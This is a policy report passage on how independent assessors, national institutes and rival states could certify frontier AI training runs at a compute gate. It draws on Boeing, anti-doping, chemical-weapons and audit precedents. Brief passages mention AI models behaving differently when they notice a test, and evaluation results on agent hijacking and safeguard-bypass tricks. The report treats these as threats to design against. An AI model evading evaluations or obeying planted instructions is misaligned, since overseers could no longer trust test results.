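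Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its investment in general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for a top company at 2025 spending levels. An independent non-profit would run the fund and rotate assessors who had worked with one company for a set period. They cite Arthur Andersen as a warning. The accounting firm earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while it audited the company's accounts, and it ignored signs of fraud.

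Under the fund, developers would no longer choose their certifiers or pay them directly, much as plants stopped choosing and directly paying their auditors in the Gujarat experiment. Its weakness is that companies would join voluntarily, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, would provide the first money. A company that disliked the results could stop contributing. At a compute gate, the law could remove that threat by making payment a condition of applying.

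If contributions were linked to investment and assessors refused many runs, developers would probably buy fewer chips and the fund would shrink. Assessors as a group would therefore earn more when they approved more. A fixed annual levy on every developer above the threshold, whether or not the developer applied that year, would avoid this conflict. It would also pay for evaluators to keep their staff during a halt, when there would be no applications to test.

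Under the new American laws in California and Illinois, developers still hire their own auditors, much as European manufacturers hire and pay their notified bodies. These laws do not require pooling.

### Boeing's employees and the FAA's signature

Paying evaluators better does not address the conflicts of interest of a developer or a government. The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX involved both, because the FAA, the US aviation regulator, had authorised some Boeing employees to check on its behalf whether the company's systems and designs met FAA requirements. The FAA issued the certificate. A regulator at a compute gate might be tempted to use the same arrangement, since developers have the most expertise.

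The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and most pilots did not know the software existed. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing was under great pressure to keep up with a new Airbus model, and tried to hold down costs and avoid delays. Notes of a 2013 meeting show that a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system, which would avoid closer scrutiny by the FAA.

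In 2016 an authorised employee raised concerns inside Boeing about what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data. Boeing did not make adequate changes, and the employee did not tell the FAA. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. Faulty sensor data then set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

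The Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, found in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had both followed the certification procedure when this happened. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegation system did not make the authorised employees independent enough.

The 2016 warning matters for the safety cases that developers would write at a gate. OpenAI's dissent reports go to the company's own leaders, and Boeing also had an insider who saw the danger. At a gate, dissent should go to the outside reviewer and the managers at the same time, so that nobody has to decide whether to pass it on.

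The FAA also had conflicts of interest. The House committee documented cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents expected safety concerns to go unaddressed, and 34% named fear of retribution as one reason colleagues kept quiet. A Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee inquiry found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times while the agency was recertifying the plane, even though the two crashes had given the FAA strong reason to be strict. In February 2022, DeFazio and Larsen (2022), who led the House inquiry, were still complaining that the agency was reluctant to consider penalties against Boeing.

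Regulators in China, the European Union, Canada and elsewhere grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. They made the right decision, but they also had less to lose from grounding an American plane, and Europe is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival. The episode shows that foreign regulators are useful when the manufacturer's own government hesitates, because their interests differ from that government's, but it does not show that they are impartial.

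In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to individually approve the company employees who do delegated work, and makes it illegal for the company's managers to interfere with them. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without direct input from the pilot. The FAA may not delegate decisions on critical new design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will react to them. Congress still allowed delegation, presumably because the FAA could not replace all the company's engineers.

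At a gate, the regulator would similarly approve the developer's testers by name, protect them from their managers, and decide for itself what to assume about the larger model. These protections would help, but the testers would still work for the developer, and many would own shares in it.

### Which remedies reach which certifier

Five remedies come up repeatedly in these cases, and most of them suit private evaluators best.

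| Remedy | Developer | Private evaluator | National institute | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Cannot apply to self-review | Works, within each specialty | Works only if several states' institutes are in the draw | Works for choosing examiners |
| Pooled fees | Does not help | Works, if payment is compulsory | Does not help, since its government sets the budget | Helps, unless a large member withholds its share |
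| Rechecks | Work for tests, less well for judgments | Work for tests, less well for judgments | Work only if somebody outside the state does them | Work if a separate team does them |
| Bans on changing jobs | Do not help | Help, but shrink the pool of experts | Help against personal favours, not political orders | Help with permanent staff, less with staff on loan |
| Publication | Helps if outsiders can repeat the tests | Helps | Helps, except where the government classifies the results | Helps, within limits on secrets |

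When a developer certifies itself, only rechecks and publication do much to limit its conflict of interest, and even then the company can approve a run that its own staff doubt. The remedy is to take away its power to certify.

A pooled and random system can remove most of private evaluators' financial conflicts, but their personal ones are harder to remove. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. Koivula and Tlaie point out that evaluators who used to work for a developer may still hold shares they cannot yet sell. A gate could bar such people from assessing their old employer but let them assess its competitors. However, the result of an assessment may also move the share prices of the assessed company's competitors, so evaluators would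 have to disclose shares in those companies too.

Barring evaluators from joining a developer soon after assessing it would remove another temptation, but it would also discourage people from entering a field that is already short of evaluators. A regulator that wanted a two-year ban would probably have to pay evaluators for part of that time.

An international body could adapt the Gujarat lottery by drawing the examiners for each application at random from a pool that excludes citizens of the applicant's state. A second team could then re-mark a sample of the tests. Member states could still influence the body's leaders, who need money and votes to keep it going. Compulsory dues paid years in advance would weaken that influence but not end it, because a large member can refuse to pay and dare the others to expel it.

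### The government's own stake

None of the five remedies removes a government's interest in its own developers. The government of A taxes them, counts on them in its rivalry with B, and may need their models for its own armed forces. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An institute in A could have no financial tie to any developer and still answer to ministers who do not want it to find the 10^26 run unsafe.

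A government could protect its institute fairly well by appointing the head for a fixed term, setting the budget several years ahead, and letting ministers overrule the institute only in a published letter giving their reasons. The letter would at least make FAA-style overruling visible to the legislature and the press. The US centre for AI testing has none of these protections.

But the same government could repeal these protections when it most wanted a larger model, or secretly ignore them, and B would have no way to tell. The Moscow anti-doping laboratory held international accreditation while it covered up for Russian athletes on the state's behalf. In Gujarat the regulator wanted honest readings, and even there outside researchers assigned the auditors at random, the auditors were paid from money raised for the study, and independent colleges did the rechecks. If A's government prefers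 a favorable finding, somebody outside A would have to control at least one of the random assignment, the auditors' pay or the rechecks.

B is the obvious outside certifier, but it has an interest in refusing. If its developers are behind, a refusal gives them time to catch up, and its examiners could find a flaw in almost any safety case if they looked for long enough. A third state with no frontier developers would have less reason to favour either side, though it might depend on A for chips or on B for trade.

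## Whether one state can rely on another's tests

The United States and China are the obvious candidates for States A and B, since their companies train most of the largest models. In 2026 the two governments began discussing testing, but neither has agreed to accept the other's results. In other fields, states that distrust each other have had to decide how far to rely on one another's inspectors and laboratories, and their arrangements give some idea of what A and B could manage.

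### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi first agreed to government talks on AI during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi's state visit to the United States in September led to two firmer commitments, listed in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The governments would hold a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The ministry's text does not mention testing or limits on training.

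On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be an exchange of methods, so American officials could describe how they test a model's knowledge of pathogens without telling China how any model scored.

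Nine days later in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi asked for coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. Trump seemed more open to rules after the summit. Frudd (2026) quotes him in the Epoch Times as saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and had agreed on some "joint guardrails".

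Bessent then announced in an interview that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. In the same interview, he called Chinese models "dangerous". VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

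Even the incident channel may carry little information. Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and neither does the White House Accord. They expect binding, verifiable agreements between the two countries to take a long time.

Some American specialists think that technical exchanges could start much sooner. At a Brookings Institution discussion in October, covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested talks on how to test for loss of control and how to test models that behave differently once they notice the test. Neither side would have to accept binding limits first. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, doubted that arms control was the right framework at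 this stage, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data needed for such negotiations.

A compute gate is much closer to arms control than to an exchange of methods. Xi and Trump would also have to agree on who oversees it. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump's words in Shenzhen seem to rule out that role for the UN.

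### American tests of Chinese models

The US testing centre at the Commerce Department has evaluated Chinese models since 2025 without an agreement. It did not need permission from the Chinese developer DeepSeek because DeepSeek publishes its weights for anyone to download. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House had asked the centre to study Chinese models, including how closely their answers followed the Communist Party's positions.

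On 30 September 2025 the centre published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, some public and others that the centre had built with universities and other federal agencies.

| What the centre measured | What it found |
|---|---|
| Ability in software engineering and cybersecurity | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
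| Hijacking, in which an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in its material | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely to obey as the American frontier models, on average |
| Answers to openly malicious requests after a common trick for getting round safeguards | A DeepSeek model complied with 94%, the American models with 8% |
| Inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the American models |

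Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report showed that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and short-sighted. Eric Hartford, an American who makes modified versions of open models, objected in an essay that the centre had found no hidden code, spyware or theft of users' data. He argued that the centre had presented an open model's ordinary weaknesses as a national security threat.

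The centre later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and in May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, a wider gap than DeepSeek's own published scores suggested. Some of the tests were private, so DeepSeek could not have trained on the questions, but it also could not check the marking. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures cited by China Daily, the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 9% on benchmark scores in May and by about 3% by October. The eight-month and 9% figures could describe the same two models, and a government can quote the one that better suits its case.

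A Chinese official would have good reasons to doubt that these evaluations are neutral. The centre belongs to the department that promotes American technology and restricts China's access to chips. On 16 November 2026 the same department issued new rules on remote access to advanced chips, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The test of Communist Party narratives also measures agreement with one government's view of the facts. China's own rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Washington would be unlikely to accept a Chinese score for that as a safety result. Some of the American models run only on their developers' servers, where the developers can add protections that a downloaded model lacks, so the 94% and 8% may partly reflect how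 each company distributes its models.

The figures may still be right. Chinese researchers can check the public benchmark scores by downloading the same DeepSeek weights and running the tests themselves. They need to trust the centre only on the private tests and on what the results imply.

China cannot test the leading American models in the same way, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private and do not offer their services in China. The American advantage may not last, though. Lee and Hedlin report that Chinese officials have visited the country's laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. They also describe a framework by the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia that would have developers withhold the weights of riskier models or suspend their release. A compute gate would mostly cover such models, and neither state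 could test the other's without an agreement.

### One sample, several laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how states can rely on a test without trusting any one laboratory. The United States, Russia and China are all members, and each has laboratories that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has approved. If inspectors need to send a sample away for analysis, they follow a fixed procedure:

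1. The inspected state's staff take the sample while the inspectors watch, or the inspectors take it themselves if the state has agreed. The state may keep a portion.
2. The inspectors seal the containers and record everyone who handles them.
3. The OPCW's own laboratory divides the sample. It adds control samples, some clean and some containing a chemical that it has chosen.
4. At least two approved laboratories analyse the set without knowing which samples are controls.
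5. The OPCW compares their results and reports them.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons regularly tests laboratories by sending them samples containing unknown chemicals, giving them 15 days to report, and grading the reports. To be approved, a laboratory needs at least two As and a B in its last three tests, and it can lose approval if its grades fall.

Russia challenged the system in 2018. After a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury, Britain asked the OPCW to check its identification of the agent. OPCW inspectors collected fresh samples, and the approved laboratories confirmed the British result. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found BZ, a different agent that Western armies had once held. The OPCW replied that the laboratory had found an ingredient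 of BZ in a control sample, where the OPCW itself had put it. The OPCW could therefore answer Lavrov's claim from its records of the controls, but Russia still did not accept responsibility for the attack. The laboratories had only identified the chemical, so governments had to decide who had used it.

Blind tests would be a suitable way to grade AI testers. A neutral group could train a set of small models, plant a hidden dangerous ability in some of them, and ask the institutes of A and B to identify those models. If A's institute found nine out of ten and B's found four, B would have some reason to respect A's testers, whatever it thought of A's government, and would learn that its own testers needed help.

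Dividing a sample is harder with AI models than with chemicals. An inspector can send a few milligrams of a chemical to four laboratories without giving any of them a weapon, but a laboratory that receives a copy of the weights has the whole model. A and B could instead take turns with one copy in a sealed test. The controls would also be less reliable than in chemistry, because A's testers would probably recognise their own country's best model by its style, and would know which result their government wanted to be low.

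### Inspectors who share a job

An international inspectorate can use another inspectorate's work without adopting its conclusions. Euratom, the European nuclear community, had been inspecting civil nuclear material in Western Europe for years when the Non-Proliferation Treaty required states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Soviet Union objected that relying on Euratom alone would amount to Western Europe inspecting itself, and the Europeans did not want two sets of inspectors doing the same work.

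Euratom and the IAEA signed an agreement in 1973 under which Euratom keeps its inspectors and its accounts of nuclear material, and the IAEA considers how well that system works. But the IAEA must also make independent measurements and reach its own conclusion about whether any material has gone missing. The two organisations went further in 1992 and adopted the principle of "one job, one person". When one inspector is enough for a task, only one does it, often with instruments that both organisations use, and both get the data.

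At a compute gate, A's institute could likewise run the tests while outsiders measured enough to reach their own conclusion. Suppose A's institute gives the 10^25 FLOP model 100 tasks and falsifies ten of the results. If outsiders then rerun 20 tasks chosen at random, they have about a 90% chance of including at least one falsified result. They must choose the tasks only after A has handed in its results, or A could report those 20 honestly and cheat on the rest. They would also need to attempt each task several times.

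Euratom's members and the IAEA were never rivals like the United States and China, so their example is limited evidence here. Argentina and Brazil are a closer match. Both had run nuclear programmes outside full international safeguards, and in 1991 they created a joint agency whose Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine plants and vice versa. The IAEA also inspects both countries. However, their relations had already improved considerably during the 1980s, and neither was giving up a lead in a technology that it thought would decide its future. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also does not oblige the United States or China to accept IAEA safeguards, since it recognises both as nuclear-weapon states.

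### Where recognition of certificates stops

Software and hardware makers often need a security certificate to sell to governments, and they don't want to repeat the same tests in every country. The Common Criteria are an international standard for these tests. About thirty countries, including the United States but not China, have agreed to accept one another's certificates without testing the product again. A manufacturer hires a licensed private laboratory to test its product, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Members periodically send experts to check one another's certification bodies.

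The standard has seven assurance levels. At the second level, the laboratory tests the product largely against its documented design. At the fourth, it also examines some of the source code, and at the highest levels the manufacturer must formally prove properties of the design. Members used to recognise certificates up to the fourth level, but since 2014 they have generally recognised them only up to the second. The exceptions are types of product, such as firewalls, for which members have jointly written detailed requirements. A smaller group of European countries recognises higher levels among its own members, especially for smart cards. Any member can also refuse recognition on national security grounds.

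The limit makes sense because results become harder to compare as testing gets deeper. Two competent laboratories that follow the same checklist should agree, but two that search for unknown weaknesses will find different ones, depending on their skill, their time and what their governments know about attacks. Jointly written requirements make some of the deeper testing comparable by specifying the steps in advance.

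A and B could probably accept each other's scores on fixed sets of questions if they agreed on the prompts, software and marking. But a gate depends most on deep tests, such as looking inside a model for signs that it is hiding an ability. Even close allies seldom accept one another's deep tests of firewalls and operating systems, so rivals are unlikely to do so for a frontier model. The jointly written requirements are the most useful part to copy, because each one A and B completed would replace some expert searching with a procedure both could repeat.

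### American inspectors and Chinese audit papers

The United States and China have one agreement in which American officials directly check Chinese certifiers, the accounting firms that audit Chinese companies listed on American stock exchanges. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American regulator of auditors, must inspect every such firm wherever it works. For more than a decade China refused full access to the firms' working papers, citing sovereignty and state secrets.

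In December 2020, after an accounting fraud at the Chinese coffee chain Luckin Coffee, Congress passed a law that would end trading in a company's shares if the board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened the period to two years. About 200 Chinese companies risked losing their American listings. In August 2022 the United States and China signed an agreement that let the board choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete audit papers and interview staff. More than 30 board staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In seven of them, they found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

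The board read the auditors' papers and judged whether the work supported the signature. It did not accept the Chinese regulators' view that the auditors were competent, and it did not audit the companies again itself. At a gate, B's examiners could review the work of A's evaluators in the same way. They would see the test plans, the transcripts and the reasons for each judgment, and they would need much less contact with the model than if they ran the tests. The papers would still contain sensitive material, but the 2022 agreement also had to deal with that problem, and under it staff could view certain personal data without taking copies.

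China agreed because its companies wanted American investors. Only one side gained access, and that side also controlled the stock market used as the threat. A state that is ahead in AI and makes its own chips has less to lose by refusing foreign examiners. Two weeks before the agreement, five large Chinese state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their papers were probably among those that worried Beijing most. A government at a compute gate might similarly move its most sensitive project out of foreign examiners' reach before opening its commercial developers to them.

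### How Moscow's laboratory cheated

The Moscow Antidoping Centre is the clearest case of a national laboratory that certified false results on its government's behalf. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) had accredited it and graded it on blind samples, much as the OPCW grades its laboratories. Its staff were competent, but when an initial test found a banned drug in an athlete's urine, they asked the sports ministry what to do and reported a clean result if the ministry wanted to protect the athlete.

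At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russia swapped its athletes' urine samples. Officers of the FSB, the Russian security service, had learned to open bottles meant to show tampering. At night, staff passed the samples through a hole in the laboratory wall and got the bottles back with clean urine that the athletes had supplied months before. Foreign observers monitored drug testing at the Games and did not notice.

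Insiders exposed the scheme. Vitaly Stepanov, who had worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, had been writing to WADA since 2010. He and his wife Yuliya, a runner who had taken banned drugs, told their story in a German television documentary in December 2014. WADA set up an independent commission, which reported in November 2015 that the laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, had destroyed more than 1,400 samples shortly before an inspection. WADA suspended the laboratory and later revoked its accreditation. Rodchenkov moved to the United States and described the Sochi swaps to the *New York Times* in May 2016.

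Investigators could then check his account against physical evidence outside Russia. Richard McLaren, a Canadian lawyer appointed by WADA, had experts examine stored bottles from Sochi. They found scratches inside the caps, salt levels that no human body could produce, and urine whose DNA did not match the athlete's. McLaren concluded that more than 1,000 athletes had taken part in or benefited from the cover-up. Even after that, somebody in Moscow altered the laboratory's database before WADA collected a copy in January 2019. WADA noticed because the new copy was missing hundreds of suspicious results that appeared in an earlier copy from a whistleblower.

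Accreditation missed the fraud because it tested whether the staff could find drugs, and they could. State A's institute might likewise score very well on a set of planted models and then report whatever its ministers wanted about A's own model. It could also test a weakened version of the 10^25 model in place of the real one.

The parties at a gate could prepare for this by storing evidence outside A's control from the start. The developer could deposit a hash of every checkpoint with a third state on the day it saved the checkpoint, which would expose a later substitute. The institute could deposit encrypted copies of its test records in the same way. If an insider then came forward, investigators could compare the insider's account with these deposits. The treaty would also have to protect the insider, which is difficult when the insider's own government is cheating.

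### What A and B could share

In all four working arrangements, the parties share the means of producing evidence more readily than the judgment that follows from it.

| Arrangement | What the parties share | What each side keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons samples | The procedure, the sample, and laboratories that have passed blind tests | The decision about who is to blame |
| IAEA and Euratom | Inspection work, instruments and data | Its own conclusion |
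| Common Criteria | The standard, and certificates up to a modest level | Most deep testing, and anything that affects national security |
| American inspection of Chinese auditors | The auditors' working papers | The American board's judgment of the auditors, and the companies that China withdrew |

Jurisdictional certification would require more trust than this, because B would have to accept a decision by A's institute as long as A's regulatory system passed inspection. The IAEA has never had to trust Euratom that much, and the American board did not trust China's regulators that much either. Foreign regulators did rely on the FAA's certificate for the Boeing 737 MAX, but each kept its own power to ground the plane and eventually used it.

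When a developer applies to train a 10^26 model, A and B could jointly write the fixed tests and mark schemes. A third state could give both countries' institutes the same blind tests of skill. A's institute would then test the 10^25 model at the developer's premises, using some sealed questions from B. Examiners from outside A would rerun a random sample of the tests and read the working papers. Each of these steps has a precedent between states that did not fully trust each other. However, no pair of rivals has combined them all, and none of the precedents involved a secret as valuable as a frontier model.

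B could then be fairly confident of A's scores on the agreed tests. It would have less reason to rely on A's search for hidden abilities, and hardly any reason to adopt A's conclusion that a model ten times larger would be safe, since honest experts could disagree about that even within A. B's government would insist on drawing its own conclusion.

The November talks allow for a modest start. Developers in both countries release some models with open weights, so an American and a Chinese institute could each test the same two models, one from each country, and compare results line by line, as the network of allied institutes did with Meta's Llama. This would reveal no secrets and would show whether the two institutes can get the same score from the same model. They should find that out before either government has to act on the other's results.

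## How many signatures to require, and what a refusal does

If the governments of A and B judge the 10^26 FLOP run separately, they may disagree, but the developer needs a single yes or no. A gate therefore needs one rule for combining reviewers' votes and another for when a reviewer refuses or does not answer.

### Three rules for three reviewers

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this problem in organisations that choose between projects. People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and the way an organisation combines their judgments affects which mistake it makes more often. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) compares a "hierarchy", where a project needs approval at every level, with a "polyarchy", where any one unit can accept it. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) adds committees, which can require any number of approvals between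 one and all.

Suppose each of n reviewers approves an application with probability p, independently of the others, and the gate requires at least k approvals. The chance that the application passes is the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j reviewers out of n. The table gives this chance for three reviewers who each approve an unsafe model 10% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows how often reviewers of frontier models would be wrong.

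| Rule | Chance of passing | Unsafe model passes | Safe model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | p^3 | 0.1% | 72.9% |
| A majority must approve | 3p^2(1 − p) + p^3 | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| Any one can approve | 1 − (1 − p)^3 | 27.1% | 99.9% |

Letting any one of three reviewers approve stops fewer unsafe models than having a single reviewer, because a developer needs only one of the three to make a mistake. That leaves unanimity or a majority. Unanimity stops a further 2.7% of unsafe models than a majority rule would, but refuses a further 24.3% of safe ones. It is therefore better if the expected harm from unsafe applications is more than nine times the expected benefit from safe ones. If one application in ten is unsafe, approving an unsafe model has to be more than 81 times as bad as approving a safe one is good. People who want a gate because they fear a catastrophe will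 think the ratio is far higher.

Sah and Stiglitz reach the same conclusion in general terms. A majority is best when both kinds of mistake are equally likely and a project picked at random would break even on average. The best number of approvals rises as the pool of projects gets worse and as reviewers are added. If a gate requires two approvals out of three, adding a fourth reviewer without requiring a third approval would raise the share of unsafe models that pass from 2.8% to 5.2%.

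Refusing a safe run does less harm than it seems, because the developer can apply again. But a developer with an unsafe model can also reapply. If each review were independent of the earlier ones, an unsafe model would have a 25% chance of passing at least once in ten applications under the majority rule, and a 1% chance under unanimity. Certifiers should review a repeat application only if the developer has changed whatever led to the refusal.

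### When one fault misleads everyone

The 0.1% figure assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a single fault misleads all three into approving. The developer might have left a bad result out of the file all three read, or the model might have recognised the reviewers' tests and behaved well throughout. Requiring all three signatures would then let an unsafe model through about 5.1% of the time (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001), roughly fifty times the original figure.

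More reviewers barely help. The next table assumes that all of them must approve.

| Number of reviewers | Unsafe model passes, no shared fault | With a 5% chance of a shared fault | With a 2.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 2.5% |

Two reviewers with a 2.5% chance of a shared fault stop more unsafe models than five reviewers with a 5% chance. A second signature therefore helps only if the second reviewer uses different tests, data or staff, since two institutes that rely on the same faulty test would make the same mistake.

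The aviation industry learned from the DC-10 airliner that separate systems can fail together. The plane had three hydraulic systems with separate pumps and fluid supplies, and the industry thought that all three could not fail at once. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart in flight, and the fragments cut the lines of all three.

At a compute gate, one reviewer could study checkpoints and training records, another could attack the developer's monitoring, and a third could set sealed questions. They would still share some sources of error, above all the developer. The blind tests with planted models would give some idea of how much their errors overlap. If three institutes each miss a tenth of the planted models and their mistakes are independent, about one model in a thousand should get past all three. If one in twenty does, their agreement on a real application is much weaker evidence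 than it looks.

### Whether extra reviewers relax

Adding reviewers may also change how carefully each one works. After the September 2001 attacks, US officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure, for three reasons. An extra component can introduce a fault that disables the whole system, as when an added aircraft engine catches fire. People shirk when they expect others to do the job. And people who feel safer take more risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

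Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tested these ideas with a computer simulation of a guard force. As managers hired more guards, security rose and then fell, because more guards meant more chances for a terrorist to join them, while the managers' ability to supervise did not grow. Shirking made the decline worse. Overcompensation did not cause a decline by itself, though it left the site more exposed to an infiltrator. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but the results depend on Ghaffarzadegan's assumptions.

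In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman describes a possible case of shirking among reviewers. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed on its return to Earth in 2004, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, but he has no direct evidence.

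The result depends on how much each added guard reduces the others' effectiveness, which is unknown. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that if each added guard cut the others' effectiveness by only a twentieth, the force would soon be almost 100% effective. He added that no public data could show which assumption was right.

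The same arithmetic suggests that reviewers would have to relax a great deal to cancel the benefit of a unanimity rule. For three independent reviewers to be no better than one careful reviewer, each would have to pass about 46% of unsafe models instead of 10% (0.46^3 ≈ 0.1). The greater danger is that they relax in the same way, for instance by all trusting whichever institute has the best reputation. Their errors would then no longer be independent, as in the shared-fault case in the previous table.

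A gate can reduce shirking by making each reviewer answerable for a named part of the case, such as the tests for biological weapons or the developer's monitoring. If a monitoring failure later caused an accident, everybody would know who had signed off on the monitoring. But if only one reviewer looks at each part, the gate loses the benefit of having several. Each part should therefore have a lead reviewer and a second one who repeats a sample of the work before seeing the lead's opinion. Reviewers in Sah and Stiglitz's model exchange only a yes or a no, but reviewers at a gate could write their opinions separately, then read one another's reasons and change their votes in writing.

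Bunn recommended testing guards with mock attacks designed by outsiders, because guards are unlikely to take their own shirking seriously. At a gate, a third state could plant a false claim in a practice safety case and see which reviewers caught it. Developers may also rely too much on the reviewers, submitting a weak safety case and leaving them to find the mistakes. Requiring a senior executive to sign the case first, with penalties for false statements, would discourage this.

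### Silence, refusal and deadlock

Reviewers do not always answer. Suppose each of the three fails to reply to 20% of applications and otherwise judges as before. If all three must approve and silence counts as approval, an unsafe model passes 2.2% of the time and a safe one 78% of the time. If silence counts as refusal, these rates fall to 0.05% and 37%.

The default therefore changes how many unsafe models pass by a factor of more than forty, and it also determines who suffers when a reviewer is slow. If the default is refusal, developers with safe models would often be refused because an institute was short of staff. Refusal is still the better default where a mistake could be catastrophic, but a substitute reviewer should take over as soon as a deadline is missed, so that an overworked institute cannot block every run by failing to respond.

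Existing rules and drafts deal with these situations very differently.

| Arrangement | Silence | One refusal | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, web version | Counts as approval after 30 days, unless the agency extends the deadline | The agency can refuse, but no single state can | A majority of the Executive Council decides |
| Scher and colleagues | The run does not start | American or Chinese inspectors can each stop the run | Existing limits stay in force |
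| World Trade Organization (WTO) | Counts as agreement | One formal objection prevents consensus | Members may vote |

The WTO row comes from South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026), which explains that members reach consensus when no member present formally objects. A gate that used this rule could approve a run while B's delegate was out of the room. To prevent this, the treaty would have to require written approval, as Scher and colleagues do.

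The WTO also shows how changing a default can move a veto from the loser of a dispute to the winner. Under the trade rules before 1995, a state that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. Since then, members adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. But appointments to the WTO's appeals body still needed consensus. The United States blocked them, and in December 2019 the body was left with too few judges to hear cases. Members of a gate's appeal panel should stay in office until they are replaced, or a state could disable the panel in the same way.

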